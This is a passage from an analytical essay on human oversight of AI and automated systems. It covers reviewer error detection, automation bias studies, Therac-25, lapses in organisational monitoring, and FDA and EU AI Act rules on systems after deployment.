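By Bayes' rule, this is the same as flagging when

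p(x | wrong) / p(x | correct) ≥ β*, where β* = ((1 − e)/e) × (C_F/C_M)

The left side measures how much more likely this degree of suspicion is when an output is wrong than when it is correct. β* is the optimal threshold. As errors become rarer, (1 − e)/e grows, so the reviewer should require stronger evidence before flagging an output.

If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, the reviewer should flag everything above

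x* = d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′

d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and x = 0 is the centre for correct outputs. A larger d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 2.17, and flagging 70% of errors is the best policy at a 1% error rate if a missed error is about 29 times as bad as a false flag. The table uses the same ratio to give the best policy at both error rates, and also for a less able reviewer with a d′ of 1.5.

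| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged, d′ = 2.17 | Correct outputs flagged, d′ = 2.17 | Errors flagged, d′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 5% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 0.3% | 5% |

The able reviewer goes from catching 70% of errors to 29% solely because they respond sensibly to errors being rare. Boredom or fading skill would also lower d′, the reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs, and hardly any errors would then be caught. The reviewer may also set a stricter threshold for flagging errors than is best for patients, because a false flag takes up the reviewer's time, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient.

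Experiments on visual search show a similar pattern. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later concluded that people had become less willing to answer "yes", but no worse at distinguishing pictures with a target from those without. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for answering "yes" when targets became rare again.

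Reviewers often get no feedback on the errors they miss. Suppose the able reviewer estimates the error rate only from the errors they catch, and keeps adjusting the threshold to that estimate. At a true error rate of 1%, the reviewer settles at catching about 62% of errors. At 0.1%, the share caught falls from 29% to 13%, then 7%, and continues towards zero, because every missed error makes the system look better than it is. Real people don't calculate like this, but they form impressions from the errors they happen to see.

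Managers can help reviewers catch more errors by planting known errors among the outputs and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce that risk. Managers would still have to accept many more false flags than seems justified when real errors are so rare.

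### The control problem

As an automated system becomes more reliable, the people supervising it find it harder to stay engaged and step in when it fails. Some writers on automation call this the control problem. On this view, the most dangerous systems are good enough for people to trust but still make serious errors. People stay alert when they use a poor system, and a system that almost never fails, such as an automatic gearbox, needs little supervision.

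In high-stakes work, designers should therefore automate only the parts of a task that the machine does considerably better than a skilled person, and leave people with real work instead of monitoring. New Zealand's public accident insurer planned such a system for processing claims. The software could accept simple claims but not decline any, and it passed the rest to staff. A software mistake might therefore cost the insurer money but could not deprive an injured person of cover.

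The arithmetic above supports part of this view. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the able reviewer catches fewer errors, but people are still safer because uncaught errors fall from 3 to about 0.7 per 1,000 outputs. Higher reliability is therefore not dangerous in itself. But if drift later returns the error rate to 1% while the reviewer keeps the stricter threshold, about 7 errors per 1,000 outputs get through, more than twice as many as if the system had never improved.

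A system that needs little supervision when it is approved may need more later, and somebody has to notice the change. One reviewer sees too few cases to do this well. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, a reviewer who recognises every error still has about a one in five chance of seeing at most one error in the next 100 outputs.

### Heart sounds from a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system gets worse. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Although the paper calls them physicians, 18 were medical students in their final year. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation,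 but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten.

The team randomly split the participants into two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The other had to answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then change its answer. Researchers call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, and many recommend it as a defence against automation bias because it makes people examine the case for themselves.

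Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Random guessing would have scored 50% on average. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode the AI in 58% of cases and gave its wrong answer in the other 42%.

Cognitive forcing, which meant having participants answer before they saw the AI's answer, didn't help. In the last block, 52% of these participants' final answers were correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small and scores varied widely, so the gap may be partly chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

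The cognitive-forcing group's answers before seeing the recommendation help explain the failure. The accuracy of these answers stayed roughly stable across the four blocks, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because of its advertised accuracy. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, just 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

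The paper proposes two possible tests of successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that was 90% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it, so their oversight reduced the harm, but a hospital would have done better without the AI.

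The results also complicate the claim that a poor system keeps people alert. This system became very poor, but most participants didn't report noticing. It had started well and came with an impressive validation figure. People's beliefs about a system's reliability may matter more than its current reliability, and those beliefs can take a long time to adjust when the system changes.

In the experiment's last block, the team also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. This flaw makes it impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from bad recommendations rather than confusing pictures. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, and the decline was much faster than most drift.

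### Mammograms and experience

An experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues offers a test of whether experience protects people from automation bias. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

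| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In the heart-sound study, experience made no clear difference, though only 11 participants were experienced doctors, too few for a strong test.

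### What laboratory tasks cannot show

These participants had medical experience but no experience with the system they were using. Staff who have worked with one system for years may know that it is less accurate for certain patients or on images from an old scanner. They also hear about its mistakes from colleagues. A short experiment with an invented AI gives participants no chance to acquire or use such knowledge. Staff may not acquire it easily at work either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

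Doctors at work also have more information than the participants in the heart-sound study, who knew little beyond the patient's sex and age group and where on the chest the recording came from. Doctors can examine the patient, read the notes, order another test or ask a colleague, and a later examination may reveal an error they missed at first. But the participants had no other patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

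The error rates were unrealistic too. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the heart recordings, far more often than a hospital would hope for from a product it had approved. Signal detection theory suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so these experiments may understate the problem in practice. However, extra information and familiarity with the system help reviewers catch errors. The laboratory results show that trained people can follow bad advice even when they could have done better alone, but they don't give a miss rate that a hospital could use in planning.

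An hour-long laboratory experiment can't show how months of working with AI affect someone's skill, so researchers have to follow doctors at work to find out.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients leave fewer patients at risk of later cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

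In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to AI software become worse at colonoscopy without it. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced the software in late 2021. The doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

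Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after it. The drop of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The cause is less certain, because the study was observational and the two periods involved different patients. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Some also doubted that doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies could lose much skill in three months. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to software that would point things out. The cause matters because practice without AI might restore a lost skill but would do little about overwork.

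*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later study from Norway, states that evidence is still scarce on whether such software improves or erodes doctors' skills. It adds that recent studies of routine practice cast doubt on the detection gains reported in earlier randomised trials. A stronger test of skill loss would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, keep their caseloads similar, and then have all of them work without it.

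### Therac-25 and the key that meant "proceed"

The case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, shows how a required confirmation can lose its meaning. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

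In the original design, operators set the treatment values in the room with the patient and then typed them again at a console outside, so that the software could compare the two sets. Operators complained that this took too long. Before the first machine went into use, the manufacturer changed the software so that pressing return copied each value across. Operators could then confirm all the values by pressing return repeatedly, but the second entry was no longer an independent check.

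The machine also stopped often, displaying the word "Malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual didn't explain. In many cases, the operator could resume treatment by pressing P, for "proceed". A therapist at one clinic reported that one kind of malfunction happened about 40 times on some days. Malfunctions almost never harmed anyone, so pressing P became routine.

In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, noticed that she had typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons. She quickly corrected it, pressed return through the remaining values and switched on the beam. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose much lower than the one prescribed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she couldn't hear or see the patient. She pressed P to continue the treatment. The display was wrong, and the patient had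 already received an enormous overdose. He received another and died five months later.

In signal detection terms, the Therac-25 operator had good reason to set a high threshold for treating a malfunction as dangerous, because almost every one she had seen was harmless. She got too many warnings, while a reviewer whose system hardly ever fails gets too few, but both learn from long experience that they can safely approve. Paying closer attention would not have helped her much, because nothing on the screen distinguished this malfunction from a harmless one.

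The operator's skill at the console helped trigger the accident. The software failed only if she made the correction within about eight seconds, and she and the hospital's physicist could reproduce the fault only after practising until they typed fast enough. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but its separate hardware safety devices shut the machine down before it could harm a patient, whether or not the operator was paying attention.

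## Why organisations stop watching after approval

Reviewers miss errors even when checking is their job. Once a system is approved, the organisation may also end that checking by moving people and money to other work. Approval itself may weaken oversight in several ways, even if nobody is careless.

Before approval, a project team has a budget, a deadline and a strong reason to look for faults, because any fault could block the approval. Afterwards, the engineers move to another project and the budget ends. A hospital ward or a benefits office then has to pay for monitoring out of its running costs. If the monitoring works well, the ward or office has little to show for the money, because staff catch errors before they hurt anyone.

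The model may also end up without an owner. The supplier, the IT department and the staff who use the model can each assume that one of the others is watching it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) warns that unclear responsibility can lead to poor oversight and missed hazards. Ordinary staff turnover can also leave a model unwatched. Suppose an organisation has 50 models, each watched by one person, and every year a tenth of the models still being watched lose that person without getting a replacement. After five years, about 20 models are unwatched.

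Approval tests cover particular data and a particular purpose, but people who took no part in them may read the approval as proof that the system is safe. Staff may then start using it for other patients or other decisions. Preston and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which a model classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did when the images resembled its training data, but its performance fell significantly on other images. An organisation that takes approval as proof of safety has little reason to pay for the checks that would reveal such a fall.

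### Who makes the claim

Several works make parts of this argument about AI in general. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It’s an Ethical Position* describes how technical staff tend to treat the human in the loop as a feature to add early and remove once systems become more trustworthy. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues against assuming that human oversight maintains itself.

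Some organisations plan from the start to take people out of the loop. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. A defence project was an exception, because national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions.

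*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to adaptive AI. It covers software that adjusts itself as it runs, for example when a news site gets a surge of visitors, whether or not the software contains a learning model. Drawing on a survey of 113 practitioners, it reports that industry prefers people on the loop, because people who took part in every adjustment would become a bottleneck. Only a handful of the survey answers it tabulates concern human involvement, so the preference may not be widespread. A preference for supervision also doesn't show that supervision lapses.

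None of these works claims that oversight lapses more in semi-supervised or adaptive AI than elsewhere. But a lapse is more worrying in an adaptive system because the model keeps changing after approval, while a locked model stays the same. If engineers update the model every month, the version in use after three years is 36 updates away from the one originally tested. And if the model trains on pseudo-labels, staff who stop labelling cases also stop producing the data that would best show whether it is getting worse.

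### Oversight as a reason to approve

A promise of oversight can help a flawed system win approval. In 2022 Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

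An agency may want to use a risk score that critics call unreliable, and a policy may allow this if an official reviews each score. Even if the official misses most of the wrong scores, the agency can answer its critics by pointing to the review. The policy has then made the score easier to adopt, but the people being scored are hardly any safer.

In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the researcher Johann Laux said that studies find people trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, which suits a business or government that wants to use AI. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* points out that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act aimed to create public trust in AI as well as prevent harm. If the mere presence of a reviewer raises trust, an organisation can gain that trust without finding out whether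 the reviewer catches anything.

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both White House policy and new state laws.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to produce evidence that their own reviewers can oversee it. His premise that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad if it means that they never can, since staff at St. Michael's in Toronto followed up alerts more often after a year than at the start. But his argument doesn't depend on oversight always failing, only on agencies adopting algorithms without that evidence.

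Green's argument also differs from the claim that oversight lapses. If he is right about a system, its oversight was already weak when it was approved and could not weaken much afterwards.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent an accident may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

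One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of its level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish also looks at the managers, who had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

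Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

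Elish explains that an autopilot works correctly under the certification rules as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certification covers how the pilot and the autopilot work together. An approval can therefore be valid even though nobody has examined the part of the system that later fails.

Operators don't always get the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, heavily publicised accidents, when few facts are known.

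*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports her premise about control. It finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail in ways often outside the human's control, and that much depends on technical design choices.

Elish's account suggests a reason for organisations to neglect monitoring. One named reviewer costs less than a monitoring team and may take the blame if something goes wrong. However, her evidence is a few accidents and their press coverage, and she examines public blame, not legal liability. She doesn't test whether organisations with someone to blame spend less on oversight.

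### Maintenance debt

Even a well-funded team with a clear owner can find a learning system hard to watch. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues draw on their experience as engineers at Google to argue that machine-learning systems are quick and cheap to build and release, but difficult and expensive to maintain. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean work that a team postpones to move fast and that takes more effort later.

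One reason is that other systems, called undeclared consumers, can use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a hospital's bed-planning software might start using a risk score that engineers built for nurses, and treat every patient who scores above 0.7 as likely to need intensive care. If the engineers later rescale the score to make it more accurate, the software starts reserving the wrong number of beds, but the engineers see only that the score has improved.

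In a direct feedback loop, a model influences its own future training data, as when only the patients it flags get a confirmatory test. Hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world, are harder to find, especially when the changes are gradual. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click on, and those clicks then change the other system. The two systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models react to each other's trades.

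Other faults cause no trouble for a long time. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new ones in the data. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them, and the model's predictions get worse. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

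Retraining can also invalidate a threshold set by hand, so the Oslo engineers had to adjust the alarm threshold for each new version of their bleed detector.

Sculley and colleagues suggest three things to monitor:

- how often the model predicts each answer, compared with how often that answer turns out to be right
- how many actions the system takes, with a limit that alerts a person when the system reaches it
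- the other systems that supply the model's data

The first check takes little effort and catches many sudden changes, but a model that guesses at random in the right proportions would pass it. It also fails completely in a self-training system if engineers use the model's own pseudo-labels as the "right" answers, because the two sets of numbers will always match.

The paper also warns that people may respond too slowly to urgent alerts, and recommends automating those responses. Following this advice makes a system safer in the short run but gives staff less practice at stepping in.

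Sculley and colleagues give no figures for how common these problems are, and they say technical debt has no strict measure that a team could track over time. A team that is still working fast may not have felt the effects of its debt yet.

More recent work suggests that developers still pay little attention to what surrounds a model. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and autonomous systems, in fields from health care to shipping. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for studying the wider system of people, tasks and tools around the technology. These were research projects, so companies with products in use may do better or worse. Systems that take actions also need more than Sculley and colleagues' checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who monitor them need a way to tell a bad action from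 one that is merely unusual. People who review only a system's overall performance need a record of its actions rather than its predictions.

### How many cases two people can check

A successful system can outgrow its oversight, because use grows after approval and the number of reviewers may not. For example, two reviewers who each have seven hours a day for checking have 50,400 seconds between them. The table shows what happens if the number of cases rises tenfold.

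| Cases a day | Time per case if they check everything | Share they can check at five minutes each | Reviewers needed to give every case five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 100 seconds | 34% | 6 |
| 5,000 | about 10 seconds | 3.4% | 60 |

At 5,000 cases a day, the two reviewers can glance at everything or examine a small share properly. If the organisation's rules require a human decision on every case, they will glance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a general weakness of keeping a human in the loop, since a high volume of cases turns review into rubber-stamping. According to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches, Green made a similar point to the *Financial Times*, saying that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

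Properly checking 3.4% of cases would prevent only about 1.7% of the harm from errors, using the earlier values for the other steps (reviewers notice 70% of the errors they see, act on 90% of those and are in time for 80%). At 500 cases a day, the checks would prevent about 17%.

The same small sample is much more useful for measuring the error rate. At 168 cases a day, the reviewers examine 3,360 cases in 20 working days. If they choose those cases at random and recognise every error, and the true error rate is 1%, their estimate would usually fall between about 0.7% and 1.3%, which is precise enough to notice if the rate doubles.

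Managers can assign reviewers to both individual decisions and monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having a person decide each case that exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest. Reviewers would then spend part of their day on these high-stakes cases and part on a random sample of the others.

### What has been measured over time

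Researchers would have to follow the same organisations for years to show that oversight declines after approval. They would record the hours staff spend on review, the share of cases staff check, who owns each model, and the number of errors in an independent sample. They would also need to study similar systems whose review never depended on an approval date, because oversight might also decline as systems age or budgets are cut.

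None of the works in this section tests whether approval causes oversight to lapse. Green surveyed policies and drew on other people's evidence about reviewers. Elish studied accidents, and Sculley and colleagues described their own experience. The interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* record what practitioners expect to happen, and Preston and colleagues reviewed projects after the fact. The causal claim is therefore an inference from plausible mechanisms. The separate claim that existing arrangements are often weak has more support.

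A one-time survey of how many hospitals monitor their models couldn't settle the matter either, because it wouldn't distinguish hospitals that had stopped monitoring from those that had never started.

The Toronto hospital did measure responses to alerts over time, and it found a rise. But the measurements come from one ward with an unusually committed team, and they don't cover scrutiny of the model.

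### When less review is reasonable

Checking every case forever would waste skilled people's time if a system has a long record of being right. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which discusses Singapore's guidelines, accepts that tools need different amounts of oversight and that the right amount can change as users gain confidence. It recommends more automation only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

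Confidence alone is a poor guide, since it can grow simply because nobody finds errors. A random sample is better evidence. If reviewers check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. If the reviewers notice only 70% of errors, these limits rise to about 1.4% and 0.14%.

This evidence applies to the model, the patients and the purpose in the sample. A team that installs a new version or opens the system to another hospital has to collect some of it again.

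Planned reductions also need triggers, or conditions that bring back fuller review. People should write these down before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. The two reviewers who check 168 random cases a day could agree to return to fuller checks after any five-day week in which they find 16 or more errors. If they recognised every error, a true error rate of 1% would set off this trigger by chance about once in 80 weeks, while a rate of 3% would set it off in about 98% of weeks. If they noticed only 70% of errors, the 3% rate would still set it off in about two weeks out of three, so they would probably respond within a fortnight. Other triggers, such as a new version, a change in a data supplier or a sudden rise in the number of actions, don't require anyone to count errors.

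Somebody also has to own the model after the project ends. That person needs paid time for the work, a deputy and the authority to suspend the system. The World Economic Forum wants oversight rules to require proof that people can override a system. An organisation could test this with a drill in which the owner suspends the model and staff carry on without it.

The plan for pain-clinic referrals falls short of these standards because it includes no random sample of the cases in which the model is confident. The Toronto committee's change from weekly to monthly meetings looks more reasonable, because the members kept reviewing the model's performance.

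## What the law requires once a system is in use

The law determines whether an organisation has to sample cases, give each model an owner or set triggers for fuller review. Regulators faced this question early in medicine, where companies need permission to sell a device and that permission traditionally covers a product that stays the same.

### The update problem

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies may sell them. If the software's model could keep learning, the FDA can approve one fixed version or permit the model to change. A fixed version can go out of date as patients and equipment change, while a changing model gives patients answers from versions the FDA has never examined. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) call this dilemma the update problem in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine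 learning-based software*.

When Gerke and colleagues wrote, every such product that FDA had allowed onto the market had a locked model, and changing the model would probably have required another review. They expected this to discourage updates. A review costs money and takes effort, and a company that proposes an update also signals that its current product has a weakness. That is awkward for the company if FDA then refuses the update or takes a long time to decide.

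In 2019, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and their co-authors proposed that regulators prioritize monitoring risks continuously. They wanted regulators to look for drift and for instability, where a model treats similar cases differently.

The 2020 paper goes further and argues that regulators should assess the whole system of people and organisations around a product. For example, FDA might approve a device on the understanding that doctors can always overrule it, but they will rarely do so if an insurer pays only for the treatment the software recommends. In its full form, the proposal might have FDA authorise a device one hospital at a time, after reviewing staffing, training and workflow. The UK's fertility regulator similarly licenses individual clinics to use mitochondrial replacement techniques.

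Gerke and colleagues concede that regulators lack the expertise and resources for this, and that it might hold back innovation. As first steps, they suggest testing how doctors and nurses react to a product's outputs, running trials in the settings where staff will use it, and reviewing usage statistics for shifts in how users treat patients. The FDA had already required the maker of IDx-DR, which screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes, to set up a training programme for users.

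### Approving a plan for change

FDA proposed approving a plan for future changes together with the device. It set out the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A company would describe how it expected its model to change and the method it would use to make those changes. It would also monitor the product in use and send FDA periodic reports on updates and performance. FDA warned that it might need new powers from Congress to implement the framework.

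Congress passed a law on such plans in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company needs no new review for a change that follows a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA may also require the plan to say how the company will notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes what a plan should contain. Both versions have the same three parts. The company lists each planned change, sets out how it will develop, test and release the changes, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. The guidance isn't binding, although the statute is. According to Healthcare Dive, FDA has authorised plans in all three of its main review routes for devices.

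The second part of the plan, the protocol, covers how the company collects and labels new data, how it retrains the model, which tests a new version has to pass, and how users learn about an update. The company has to keep its test cases away from the people developing the model. It should also commit to recording any failure it can't resolve and not releasing the change that caused it.

A plan can let a company retrain a model on new data, extend it to images from another make of scanner, or add a claim about a subgroup of the original patients. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and normally within the conditions and patients it was approved for. The 2019 paper was more permissive, and suggested a plan might allow software that spots early signs of a disease to become an aid to definitive diagnosis.

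FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original. If the new version passes the tests in the plan, the company can release it without another review. In a variation, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new review before it can advertise this ability, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions.

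Gerke and colleagues had used an earlier version of this example to argue that a better model may not give better care. If an alarm sounds 15 minutes before anything is visibly wrong, staff may start to doubt and ignore it. A new review lets FDA consider this risk. An update that reduces false alarms would probably also change how staff respond, but the company could make it under the plan without a new review. FDA does ask companies whether testing on stored data is enough or whether users need to try the new version.

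FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank. Suppose the original software detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose two points and lower sensitivity to 80%. FDA therefore recommends also comparing each new version with the original, which would keep sensitivity at 88% or above.

Checking this takes a lot of human work, because somebody has to establish which recordings contain a real episode. If a new version detected 90% of the episodes in a test, the company would need about 865 episodes to get a 95% margin of error of two percentage points. Companies may be tempted to reuse the same test cases for every update, and FDA asks how they will prevent developers from gradually learning what is in them.

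The FDA will also consider plans under which software installs its own updates, as the Parkinson's dosing software that RAPS describes might do. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that companies limit how much an automatic update can change.

### What FDA sees afterwards

A change control plan protects the learning loop, especially the decision to release a new version. The company has to convince FDA in advance that its method is sound, and then it applies the method itself and keeps the records. FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes made under a plan. If the company later applies for another change, it should include a summary of the updates it has made, but it may not need to apply for years.

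If a company doesn't follow its plan, FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court order. But FDA has to find out first, and most of the evidence is in the company's own files.

The guidance is less strict about monitoring than about testing. FDA "anticipates" that companies will monitor safety and performance as they make changes, and asks them to describe their plans. It asks how the company will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, how it will notice worse performance in one group of patients, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. FDA also asks whether the company has a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why it doesn't need one, so a company can try to argue that it doesn't.

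A broader draft from January 2025 would go a little further. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers should "in general" have a plan to monitor performance after release. MedTech Dive reports that the director of FDA's device centre has said the centre plans to issue a final version.

FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what methods people already use at scale, what prompts them to look more closely at a device, and how they divide the work between experts and automatic monitoring. The request created no duties, and comments closed on December 1, 2025. The agency's device centre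 lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

FDA justifies this approach by arguing that software improves through many small changes, and that reviewing each one separately would delay improvements that help patients. A plan lets FDA examine the company's method once, before anyone depends on the result. This is a reasonable trade-off if the company follows its method and the method remains suitable, but FDA has arranged little independent checking of either.

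Change control plans also do little to keep a human in the decision loop. For some software, FDA treats a doctor's review as a reason to regulate less. *AI as health care*, by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises on FDA rules, describes the agency as relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently, which the firm sees as support for innovation. But a busy doctor who can review a recommendation won't necessarily do so. Green's objection to policies that excuse flawed algorithms because a person oversees them also applies here.

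### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both loops. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act divides legal duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

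| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Steps it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Noticing and acting |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use | Reviewing, noticing and acting |
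| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Finding faults and correcting later versions |

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, either by building in oversight measures where feasible or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to disregard an output in any particular case and to stop the system safely. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. It requires the provider to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggest that awareness offers little protection.

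The article sets stricter requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. With some exceptions for policing and border control, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both confirm only 9%. If they are wrong about the same blurry photographs, the figure could be as high as 30%. EDPS notes that a second reviewer can either check the first decision or work in parallel without knowing it. Working in parallel better prevents the first judgement from influencing the second.

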